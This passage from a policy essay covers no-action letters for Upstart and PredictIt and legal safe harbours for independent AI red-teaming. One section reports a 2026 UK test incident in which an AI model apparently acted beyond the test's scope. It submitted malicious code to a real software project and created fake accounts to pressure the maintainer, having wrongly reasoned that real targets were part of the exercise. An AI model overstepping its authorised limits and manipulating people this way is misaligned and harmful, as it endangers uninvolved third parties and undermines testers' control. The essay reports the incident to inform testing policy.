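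This is quick and cheap, and it saves the second broker the cost of asking. But an agency that writes a rule normally has to publish a draft and consider objections, whereas customers and rivals have no say in a letter. According to Ropes & Gray's *Amy Longo Comments on Financial Regulators' Use of No-Action Letters* (2023), people also long treated the letters as staff decisions that no court could review.

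### Upstart's letter

Upstart runs a lending platform for banks. Its model applies machine learning to ordinary credit records and an applicant's education and job history to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and other traits. A lender can break it unintentionally if its criteria disadvantage one group without a good enough reason. Manatt's *New From the CFPB* reports that Upstart was unsure whether it had done enough to comply, so it was wary of marketing its loans more widely.

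In September 2017 Upstart received the first no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that polices consumer lending. Staff had "no present intention" of recommending action over the model, the CFPB (2017) wrote, subject to these terms:

- The letter covered only Upstart, and only the model it had described.
- Upstart had to follow a compliance plan, which was confidential, and share information about its lending decisions with the Bureau.
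- The letter expired after three years, but Upstart could ask to renew it.
- Staff could revoke it at any time and for any reason, though they planned to give Upstart a chance to respond first.
- If Upstart misstated the facts or broke a condition, the letter would no longer apply, and staff could take action over past conduct.

Unlike an SEC letter, Upstart's letter was no use to other lenders, because it expressly excluded everyone but Upstart. Outsiders also couldn't check whether Upstart was keeping its promises, since most of those promises were in the confidential plan.

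### What the lending data showed

The Bureau published some of Upstart's results after 22 months. *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* compares Upstart's model with a hypothetical traditional one that used only standard credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23–29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Applicants with fairly low credit scores, from 620 to 660, were about twice as likely to get a loan. Upstart found no differences between groups that called for further analysis under its compliance plan.

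These results are encouraging, but Upstart ran the simulations itself and the Bureau did not repeat them. Upstart also built the traditional model used for comparison, and a weak one would have made Upstart's lending model look better.

The comparison also couldn't show whether Upstart treated groups equally. Suppose the traditional model approves 50 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants. If both figures rise by 27%, Upstart's model approves about 64 and 38. Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to about 25, and Black applicants are still 60% as likely as white applicants to be approved.

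In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a non-profit, published a test of Upstart's lending that needed no access to the company's model. Staff applied for dozens of loans on Upstart's website as a fictional 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000 a year, changing only the college he had attended (KPBS, 2020). The center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) found that on a $30,000 loan (WSHU, 2020), a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay $3,499 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Graduates of New Mexico State University's Las Cruces campus, which has many Hispanic students, would also pay more.

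*Use of Educational Data*, from Senator Warren's office, suggests that the model was responding to the lower average test scores of Howard's incoming students, which would mean it penalized a borrower for his classmates' scores.

The test was small, and all the applications described the same man. It showed that the choice of college could change the price of a loan, but it did not measure how Black borrowers fared overall. Its results are therefore consistent with Upstart's figures, which were averages over large groups. A model can lower the average cost of credit for Black applicants and still set higher prices for Howard graduates than for otherwise identical applicants.

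The Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, then negotiated with Upstart. They arranged a review of the model's effect on borrowers of colour under NAACP LDF's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), which took effect on 1 December 2020. The law firm Relman Colfax carried out the review as independent monitor and published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

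The monitor found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals for Black applicants, according to CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025). That does not prove Upstart broke the law, because a lender may be able to justify a disparity if its criteria predict who will repay. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to assess compliance, and the monitor ended the relationship. After three years of expert work, there was still no agreed answer to the legal question that had led Upstart to ask for a letter.

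### Why Upstart gave up its letter

The Bureau renewed the letter on 30 November 2020, the day before the auditing agreement took effect. The new version also covered the Bureau's powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices. Upstart's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 16 December. In 2021 its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion through the platform.

The 2020 letter required Upstart to tell the CFPB about significant changes to its model before making them. On 13 April 2022, Upstart notified the CFPB that it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB wanted time to study them, but Upstart asked to end the letter instead, and the CFPB did so on 8 June. Upstart said it had to keep its models accurate while the economy was changing quickly, according to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022).

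Both sides had a reasonable case. A lender that cannot update its model during an economic shock may misjudge who can repay, which hurts borrowers as well as investors. But the Bureau had made its promise about a particular model, and the new variables might have affected groups differently. Upstart could give up the letter because the law never required it to have one. By 2022 it was a large public company, and it evidently valued the freedom to change its model more than the Bureau's promise.

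The Bureau later concluded that the letter had helped Upstart commercially. Other lenders had similar models, but Upstart became the market leader after it got the letter, and outsiders seem to have taken the letter as an endorsement. This sequence doesn't prove that the letter caused Upstart's growth. The evidence of misuse is clearer for Payactiv, which advances workers' wages and held a similar approval from the Bureau's sandbox. The Bureau found evidence that Payactiv was using the approval in its marketing to suggest official endorsement. After the Bureau warned that it might end the approval, Payactiv asked the Bureau to end it.

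### The Bureau's policy since 2022

The Bureau scrapped its no-action policy in September 2022, after a review found that the policy had not encouraged innovation that helped consumers. In January 2025 the Bureau introduced a much stricter one. It would never give a letter to just one firm on a topic, and would invite an applicant's competitors to apply. It would publish applications for 60 days of public comment. Letters would last two years, and holders could not advertise them. A letter would end automatically if the holder materially changed its product without an amendment.

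These rules address most of the complaints about Upstart and Payactiv, but the last rule fits AI badly. A lender may retrain its model every few months, and if each new version needs an amendment, the company will either stop improving the model or do without a letter, as Upstart did. The policy would have worked better if it had defined in advance which changes were material, such as those that shifted any group's approval rate by more than a set amount.

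Under new leadership, the Bureau withdrew the policy on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other documents, before anyone could see how it would work in practice. The withdrawal "is not necessarily final", according to Reg Report's *Acting CFPB head Vought rescinds 67 guidance documents issued since 2011* (2025), but the Bureau does not appear to have restored or replaced the policy.

Lenders may not miss the Bureau's no-action letters much. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* notes that the Bureau has dropped most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, and a promise not to sue gives lenders little added protection when the agency seldom sues. State authorities and private borrowers can still sue lenders, and a letter from the Bureau could never have prevented that.

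### Research markets from Iowa to PredictIt

The second case began with professors who wanted to know whether a market could predict elections better than polls. In such a market, people trade event contracts, which typically pay $1 if a candidate wins and nothing if she loses. A price of 60 cents therefore suggests that traders put her chances at about 60%.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) normally requires anyone who runs a derivatives market to register as an exchange. Its staff gave the University of Iowa no-action relief for the Iowa Electronic Markets in 1992 and again in 1993. The markets were small, with at most 2,000 traders per election and $500 per person in any contract. Faculty ran them without extra pay, and nobody advertised them.

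In 2014 Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, asked for similar treatment for a market that became known as PredictIt. The Iowa letter served as a model for this request, much as SEC letters do for later applicants. Victoria wanted higher limits to make its prices more accurate, and it justified the new stake by inflation, since $500 in 1992 was worth $844.99 in 2014. CFTC staff (2014) agreed to the changes. The table includes the terms PredictIt received after the dispute that followed.

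| | Iowa, 1990s | PredictIt, 2014 | PredictIt, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 2,000 per election | 5,000 per contract | No limit |
| Largest stake per person in a contract | $500 | $850 | $3,500, rising with inflation |
| Who runs it | Unpaid faculty | Three professors and an administrator, all unpaid | A non-profit, which may hire a company for daily operations |
| Political topics | Elections | Political events, with US election outcomes as examples | Elections and other significant political questions, such as court rulings and new laws |

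In 2012 the CFTC banned Nadex, a commercial exchange, from listing political contracts. CFTC staff treated PredictIt differently because it was academic, non-profit and small. Under the 2014 letter, traders could put at most $4.25 million into one contract (5,000 people at $850 each). But the letter didn't limit the number of political contracts, so it didn't cap the size of the whole market.

The letter mentioned a commercial partner only in a footnote. The partner, Aristotle International, sells technology to political campaigns and would check traders' ages and identities.

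### The dispute over the terms

PredictIt grew from about 15,000 funded accounts in 2015 to more than 43,000 in 2019. In June 2022 CFTC staff told the university that it had broken the terms, and on 4 August they withdrew the letter. They ordered PredictIt to close all remaining positions by 15 February 2023 but did not say which terms the university had broken. The CFTC (2023) gave its reasons in March 2023, when it replaced the withdrawal with a preliminary decision and invited objections. The university's lawyers, Nightingale and Barker (2023), answered each charge in *Victoria University of Wellington response to CFTC Letter No. 23-03*.

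The CFTC said Aristotle was running the market. The university replied that the letter did not limit what contractors could do, and that it had been open about Aristotle's role since 2017. By 2021 Aristotle ran the website, wrote market questions, settled contracts, and handled complaints and publicity. The university conceded that it had found it necessary "substantially to outsource platform operations". The CFTC has the better argument, because its staff had based their promise on a market that professors would operate, and telling a regulator about a change is not the same as getting its consent. The university and Aristotle had asked for amendments in 2017 and 2019, but the original letter was still in force in 2022.

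A university subsidiary received $2,000 a month from user fees, which the CFTC considered forbidden compensation. The CFTC also suspected that fees of 10% on profits and 5% on withdrawals brought in far more than a small market needed. The university called the monthly payment a contribution to its overheads. It said the platform had lost money overall since it opened and the fee on profits came to less than 1.25% of trading volume. The CFTC offered no financial accounts to support its suspicion, so this allegation looks weak.

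The CFTC listed 17 markets that it thought fell outside the letter, including markets on the number of US Ebola cases and how often Donald Trump would tweet. The university pointed out that PredictIt had offered 6,829 markets and that staff had objected to only three of the 17. It had closed the Ebola market as soon as a CFTC official complained in November 2014. The same official had written that the letter allowed "some flexibility", which PredictIt took to permit any meaningful political question. In 2020 a new official wanted markets to relate closely to a particular election.

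The CFTC gave those 17 markets as examples, so the number in dispute was probably higher. Fourteen of PredictIt's first 33 markets were not about elections, so on a strict reading of the terms it was breaking them within a month. But this also counts against the CFTC, which could see the markets on a public website and let most of them continue for years.

The university could also show that researchers used the data. By mid-2017, 100 academics had joined its data-sharing programme, and PredictIt had met 42 data requests in the previous year. Four American universities and colleges, including Berkeley and West Point, used the market in teaching. Under the test from the whaling case, the question would be whether the research needed a market as large as PredictIt. The university could argue that it did, since thin trading distorts prices, but neither side seems to have worked out how many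 traders would have been enough.

### *Clarke v. CFTC*

In September 2022 people and organisations connected with PredictIt sued the CFTC in Texas. The university did not join them. The plaintiffs argued that the withdrawal was arbitrary because the CFTC gave no reasons, and that the letter was a kind of licence, which an agency can't revoke without following certain steps. The trial court did not rule on their request for an emergency order, so they appealed.

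The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sided with the plaintiffs 2–1 in July 2023. According to Courthouse News, the majority held that they could sue even without the university. It rejected the argument that courts cannot review the withdrawal of a no-action letter, and found that this withdrawal was probably arbitrary. It ordered the trial court to protect PredictIt while the case continued.

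The court dismissed the CFTC's detailed letter of March 2023 as a justification invented after the fact, according to Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators*. Brookings adds that the ruling departs from the position of other federal appeals courts and could affect every agency that issues no-action letters, including the SEC and the CFPB.

The requirement to give reasons seems fair. Traders had bought contracts on the 2024 election expecting to hold them until the result, and staff had already explained their objections to the university in person, so writing them down would have taken little effort. The danger is that officials will respond by granting fewer letters, because using a letter to learn about a new product is a much bigger commitment if staff can no longer withdraw it easily and ending it may take years of litigation.

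### The settlement and after

In July 2025 the CFTC gave way and amended its letter to permit most of what it had accused PredictIt of doing. It allowed the university to hand PredictIt to a new American non-profit, the Prediction Market Research Consortium, whose board of academics chooses the markets. It also expressly allowed the non-profit to hire Aristotle for daily operations, removed the cap on traders, and accepted a wide range of political topics.

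Some of the changes are improvements. Academics now have the defined and feasible job of choosing the questions, and the non-profit must answer staff requests for proof of compliance. The CFTC's claim that the $3,500 limit will keep the market "small-scale" is less convincing. If 20,000 people each staked the maximum on one contract, it would hold $70 million, more than 16 times the old ceiling.

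On 22 July the trial court entered a final judgment for PredictIt. According to PredictIt (2025), the court declared the CFTC's earlier attempts to close the market invalid and barred any future attempt based on the market's current structure and features. CFTC staff had kept the right in 2014 to end the relief at their discretion, but by 2025 they had largely lost it, partly because of new leadership at the CFTC, which PredictIt thanked for its support.

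Aristotle also benefited. *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the CFTC licensed Aristotle in September 2025 to run a fully regulated exchange and clearing house. Aristotle had applied in late 2021, while running PredictIt under the research letter. *Underdog Buys Aristotle DCM, DCO Spots* (James, 2026) reports that Aristotle sold the exchange business to Underdog, a fantasy sports company, in March 2026 but kept control of PredictIt. PredictIt apparently still operates under the letter.

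Running a research market for years gave Aristotle working software, customers and a well-known name, though it is impossible to say how much this helped it win those licences. An AI company that ran a university's experimental service could gain the same things without making a profit from the research, so requiring the project to be non-profit would not prevent this. A regulator could instead require the university to own the software and the customer data, or open the operating contract to competition every few years.

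### Better terms for an AI research letter

The CFTC and PredictIt disagreed over conditions that required judgement, such as who was really operating the market and which questions were political. None of the CFTC's charges concerned the limits of 5,000 traders and $850 stakes, which software can enforce and anyone with access to the accounts can check. A letter for an AI trial could limit the number of users, the length of the trial and the computing power, and the regulator could check all three from logs. The letter would still need a condition about purpose, but the regulator would rely on it much less.

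Disputes about the remaining conditions are easier to settle early. The only written guidance PredictIt received on topics was an email, and officials later gave narrower interpretations orally. If staff had answered each new question in writing and published the answers, the university would have known what the letter allowed, and the CFTC would have had a clear record for court. This takes staff time, and the CFTC complained about the time it had spent on a market that was supposed to need no supervision, so an agency should grant a no-action letter only if it can spare the time.

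The simplest way to avoid a fight over withdrawal is to give every letter an end date. Upstart's first letter lasted three years, so the Bureau could have ended the relief by letting it expire. PredictIt's letter had no end date, and the CFTC had to withdraw it after people had come to rely on it. Renewal should also require fresh evidence, or repeated renewals will make the relief permanent. A market or trial still running at the end of the term would need time to wind down, and the letter should set that period at the start.

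The agencies also learned less than they could have. PredictIt's data went mainly to academics. The 2014 letter did not require regular reports to the CFTC, and three years later the agency had to ask for basic facts about fees and traders. The CFPB required data from Upstart but relied on the company's own analysis of it. Outsiders ran the tests that raised the hardest questions, first with a fictional borrower and later with access to the model. A no-action letter for an AI product should therefore give an independent auditor access from the first day. The parties should also agree beforehand on how the auditor will decide whether a result is acceptable, a question Upstart and its monitor left until after the results were in.

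## Legal protection for independent AI safety testing

AI law places few duties on people who test someone else's model. Testers are more likely to run into the developer's terms of service, an older law on hacking or copyright, or a closed account. An exemption from an AI law removes none of these obstacles, so many safety researchers have asked for safe harbours instead.

Most independent testers examine products that are already on sale and don't supply an AI system to anyone. But the EU's AI Act may burden academics who publish a model, and a laboratory that buys a banned system to study its faults could be liable for using it.

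| Obstacle | What the researcher risks | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under AI law | A regulator's fine | The legislature |
| Terms of service that forbid testing | A lawsuit for breach of contract | The company |
| Account suspension | Losing the model, along with any other work that depends on it | The company |
| Hacking law | Prosecution or a lawsuit | The legislature, or often the company by authorising the test |
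| Copyright law on digital locks | Prosecution or a lawsuit | The legislature or, in the United States, the Librarian of Congress |
| Laws against making or possessing certain images | Prison | The legislature |
| No access to a model's inner workings or to unreleased models | Being unable to do the research | The company, or a law that requires access |

### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

The best-known proposal is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before someone hostile does. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this work. To their knowledge, four companies had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended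 the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he investigated what he called its "visual plagiarism problem".

Researchers reported that they had adapted to the risk. Some chose milder tests than they thought the danger justified, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Others waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Many tested Meta's Llama models because anyone can download them, so no company can cut off a researcher's access by closing an account. Researchers also had the impression that knowing people at a company made it easier to join its access programme.

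This evidence came from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leaves out people who were deterred from doing safety research at all. They also withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. The paper shows that suspensions happened but gives little idea of how much research they prevented.

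It proposed that companies make two voluntary promises:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company would not sue anyone who tests its model in good faith and follows its published rules. It would treat the test as authorised under hacking law and waive any terms of service that forbid it.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, would restore any that it suspended by mistake, and would offer a transparent appeal.

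In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules cover and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

The promises protect researchers much less if the company alone decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for traditional security research, such as finding a way into other users' accounts, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher whose results embarrassed the company would have depended on its goodwill. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that companies give up this discretion.

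Under the proposed technical safe harbour, companies would let universities and non-profits approve researchers. Each institution would get its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted data from Meta's social networks. The weakness, acknowledged in the proposal, is that a company could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.

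### What companies have offered since

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, but it remained unclear exactly which activities this covered. In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues reported in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

HackerOne, which runs programmes where firms invite hackers to report flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It covers tests of a model's behaviour, including tests for unintended outputs and ways around its safety rules. HackerOne tells companies that they should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that they may not withdraw protection retroactively. It says that if a company and a researcher disagree, they should look to established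 practice in security research.

These terms meet the main demand of the 2024 proposal, but companies don't have to adopt them. HackerOne turns on its safe harbour for traditional security research by default in every new programme, but a company has to opt in to the one for AI. Adopting the AI safe harbour doesn't change which products a programme covers, so a company could display the badge and still exclude its most popular chatbot. Because HackerOne describes the safe harbour as protection from legal action, a company may also still be free to close a researcher's account.

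A standard text is still useful because a doctoral student can read one set of terms instead of a dozen, and a company that refuses to adopt the text has to explain why.

### Prosecutors and the Copyright Office

In the United States, the hacking law that most worries researchers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the Act. To qualify, researchers must test in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to make products or their users safer.

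The Justice Department's policy resembles a no-action letter addressed to everyone. It restrains federal prosecutors, but a company can still sue, and a later administration could change the policy. It also covers only security research. Someone who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's messages has found a security flaw, but someone who shows that it gives worse career advice to women probably hasn't, and so can't be sure that the policy applies. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) similarly complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne meant its AI safe harbour to build on the Justice Department's policy.

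Copyright law is a less obvious obstacle to independent testing. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output.

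The office refused the exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, then head of the office, accepted that the trustworthiness of AI mattered. But she found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, and thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to help. Suzy Wilson, another official at the office, said the decision was not a judgement on the research itself, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024)).

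The Copyright Office recommends an exemption only if the evidence shows that the conditions for one are more likely than not to be met (Federal Register, 2024). The researchers had plenty of evidence that companies close accounts, but a copyright exemption wouldn't reopen those accounts. NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, disagreed and supported an exemption.

Some supporters of the rejected exemption were still pleased, because researchers don't need an exemption from section 1201 if it doesn't cover these tests. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, had repeatedly asked the Copyright Office to confirm that common methods of testing AI don't violate the section, and it welcomed the final rule as that confirmation, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. A court could still disagree, but a company that sued a researcher under section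 1201 would now have to argue against the Copyright Office's reading. The decision removed some legal doubt but didn't address account bans or terms of service.

### Britain's defence for authorised testers

A company's promise not to sue testers can't make a crime legal. This matters most for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal to make or possess in the UK even if they are entirely synthetic. A developer who tested whether a model would produce such images risked committing the offence if it did. In *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds such images online and works to have them removed, makes the same point about testers who create illegal images inadvertently.

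The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that developers therefore could neither identify when a safeguard failed nor verify that a repair had worked. Meanwhile, the foundation acted on 199 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2024 and 426 in the same months of 2025.

Sections 111 and 112 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 let the Secretary of State create a defence for people authorised to do "technology testing". The term covers both investigating whether someone built or adapted a tool to make illegal images and testing whether a technology could be used to make them. An investigator could examine a tool that criminals pass around, and a developer could check an ordinary image generator before release. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images of adults made without their consent.

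To claim the defence, a tester needs authorisation in advance, however good their motives. Ministers can attach conditions to the authorisation, suspend it or withdraw it. They can also charge fees to recover their costs and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers, and the memorandum adds officials in government departments. The Act does not exclude universities or journalists, but they too would need a minister's approval.

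Such a narrow defence seems right here. The images are harmful in themselves, sometimes because they show real children. A broad exemption based on purpose would also let offenders claim to be researchers, which prosecutors might struggle to disprove.

The power appears to have had little practical effect so far. It came into force on 29 June 2026, but testers get no protection until ministers make regulations and Parliament approves them, and none appear to have been made by early December. The government promised an expert group to help design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing.

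Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that the NSPCC, a children's charity, objected that testing should be compulsory. The defence allows developers to test their models but does not require them to, so careless developers can still skip testing. However, once testing is legal, developers lose their best excuse for not doing it, and Parliament could more easily require it.

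### Impostors

Companies have reason to fear that criminals will pose as researchers. When someone asks a chatbot hundreds of questions about making a weapon, an automated filter can't easily distinguish a researcher testing the safeguards from a person who wants to make the weapon.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour depends on conduct, which a court or independent reviewer can judge afterwards. Someone who finds a flaw and sells it breaks the rules and so isn't protected. They argue that a safe harbour gives malicious users nothing they didn't already have, because it doesn't excuse breaking the law.

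The legal safe harbour guards well against impostors, because anyone who invokes it still has to show that he reported the flaw and respected other people's privacy. The technical safe harbour guards against them less well. If a company exempts an account from its usual filters and the user turns out to be a criminal, closing the account a month later doesn't take back the information he has already obtained.

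Legal protection for researchers should depend on how dangerous the answers from their tests could be. For tests of bias, privacy or copyright, a company can leave researchers' accounts open and investigate complaints afterwards. For tests involving weapons or cyberattacks, someone should check the researcher first. A university has good reason to do this carefully if it is responsible for how its access keys are used.

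### Safety research that makes models more capable

Another objection is that safety research can produce more powerful AI. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI to do what people want, and it then helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT.

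Safety research often overlaps with work that makes AI more capable or helps attackers. A researcher who works out how a network represents a problem may also find a way to make it solve the problem faster. To measure how well a model can hack, testers have to give it good tools and instructions, which could also help an attacker. Dual-use research in biology raises the same difficulty, and officials have spent more than a decade trying to define which experiments are dangerous.

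The objection is strong against a broad exemption for anyone who trains models in the name of safety. A company could develop a much better training method, describe it as work on reliability and be at least partly right. The objection is much weaker against protecting people who test finished products, because they usually learn where a model fails without making it more capable. They may discover an attack that others could copy, but a confidentiality period gives the developer time to respond.

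It makes sense to base legal protection on what researchers do instead of why they do it, because "testing a released model and reporting the results to its developer" is far easier to verify than "safety research".

### A test that reached a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, showed in July 2026 that even official testers can put outsiders at risk. It was measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the test environment was also connected to the real internet.

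On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of its 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

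The internet connection was deliberate. The Institute tested models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they could do if misused. Anthropic notes that internet access was then standard in the Institute's cyber tests but no longer is. In separate incidents at Anthropic, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

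Both organisations published their analyses on 23 October. The Institute's researchers reran the situation in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

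Testers would therefore be unwise to rely on a model to notice when a test has reached the outside world. The Institute now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. It has been adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and has searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

A safe harbour from Anthropic would not have settled who was responsible, because a company can waive only its own right to sue, not the rights of a software maintainer who never agreed to take part. HackerOne's definition of good faith also requires researchers to design their tests to avoid harming the public, and a tester who gives an agent with hacking skills access to the open internet may not meet it. The Record reports that this and similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised questions about liability and disclosure across the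 industry.

The incident strongly supports placing conditions on testing but is a weak argument against testing itself. The Institute disclosed the incident within a week, and its follow-up experiments revealed something important about how models justify harmful actions. As the Institute said in August, harm can come from agents in research settings as well as from people who misuse them (MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026)). Any safe harbour that covers agents should therefore require testers to use an isolated network, or live monitoring if the test needs the internet, and to tell anyone they affect.

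### Authorised testers, good-faith rules and vetted access

Good-faith rules don't help researchers who need non-public access, which a company has to grant. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, through a programme for defensive security work called Project Glasswing. After the misconfigured tests, it also agreed to let METR investigate for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information.

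| Design | Example | Who decides, and when | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised testers | The UK's testing defence | A minister, before the test | Tests that would otherwise be crimes | It can be slow, and it leaves out anyone the government doesn't approve |
| Good-faith rules | HackerOne's AI safe harbour | The company and researcher, or a court, usually after the test | Finding faults in products on public sale | Researchers can't be certain of protection when they start |
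| Vetted access | METR's agreement with Anthropic | The company, before the test | Unreleased models, internal records and models without their usual safeguards | The company can choose evaluators it expects to be friendly |

These designs complement one another. A student who suspects that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice should be able to check without a minister's permission, but access to a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off should require more than good faith.

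Vetted access tends to produce the deepest evidence, but its independence is the most open to doubt. METR could see far more than the public because Anthropic agreed to it, and another company could refuse. One remedy is to have a public body choose the evaluators for the most powerful models and to require developers by law to give them access. The EU's AI Office can already run its own evaluations of general-purpose models, which is a step in this direction.

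### Whether broad exemptions have helped safety research

There is little sign that research exemptions and regulatory sandboxes have protected independent AI safety testing. The EU's research exemption can reduce a laboratory's paperwork when it builds its own experimental models, but it doesn't give anyone the right to test a company's product.

Sandboxes have contributed even less to independent research because they admit firms with something to sell. The firm proposes the test and, in the EU, can keep the exit report confidential. Regulators may learn about safety from sandboxes, but an outside researcher who doubts a company's claims cannot take part unless the regulator invites them.

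Targeted protections fit the obstacles to safety testing much better than broad exemptions do. The British defence addresses a specific crime that made a specific test impossible, and a promise not to sue good-faith researchers deals directly with the threat of a lawsuit. There is still little evidence of results. Nobody appears to have used the British defence yet, and there is no good count of the tests that safe harbours have made possible. The case for targeted protections is mainly that they remove barriers researchers can name, whereas defenders of a broad exemption have to assume that AI law was the barrier.

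Voluntary promises have left gaps for more than two years. A legislature could close the main one by requiring the largest developers to offer a safe harbour for independent safety testing of their publicly available models, with an independent body to hear appeals against account bans. Developers could still suspend an account immediately if they saw a serious danger, but they would have to give the researcher a reason and accept the appeal body's decision.
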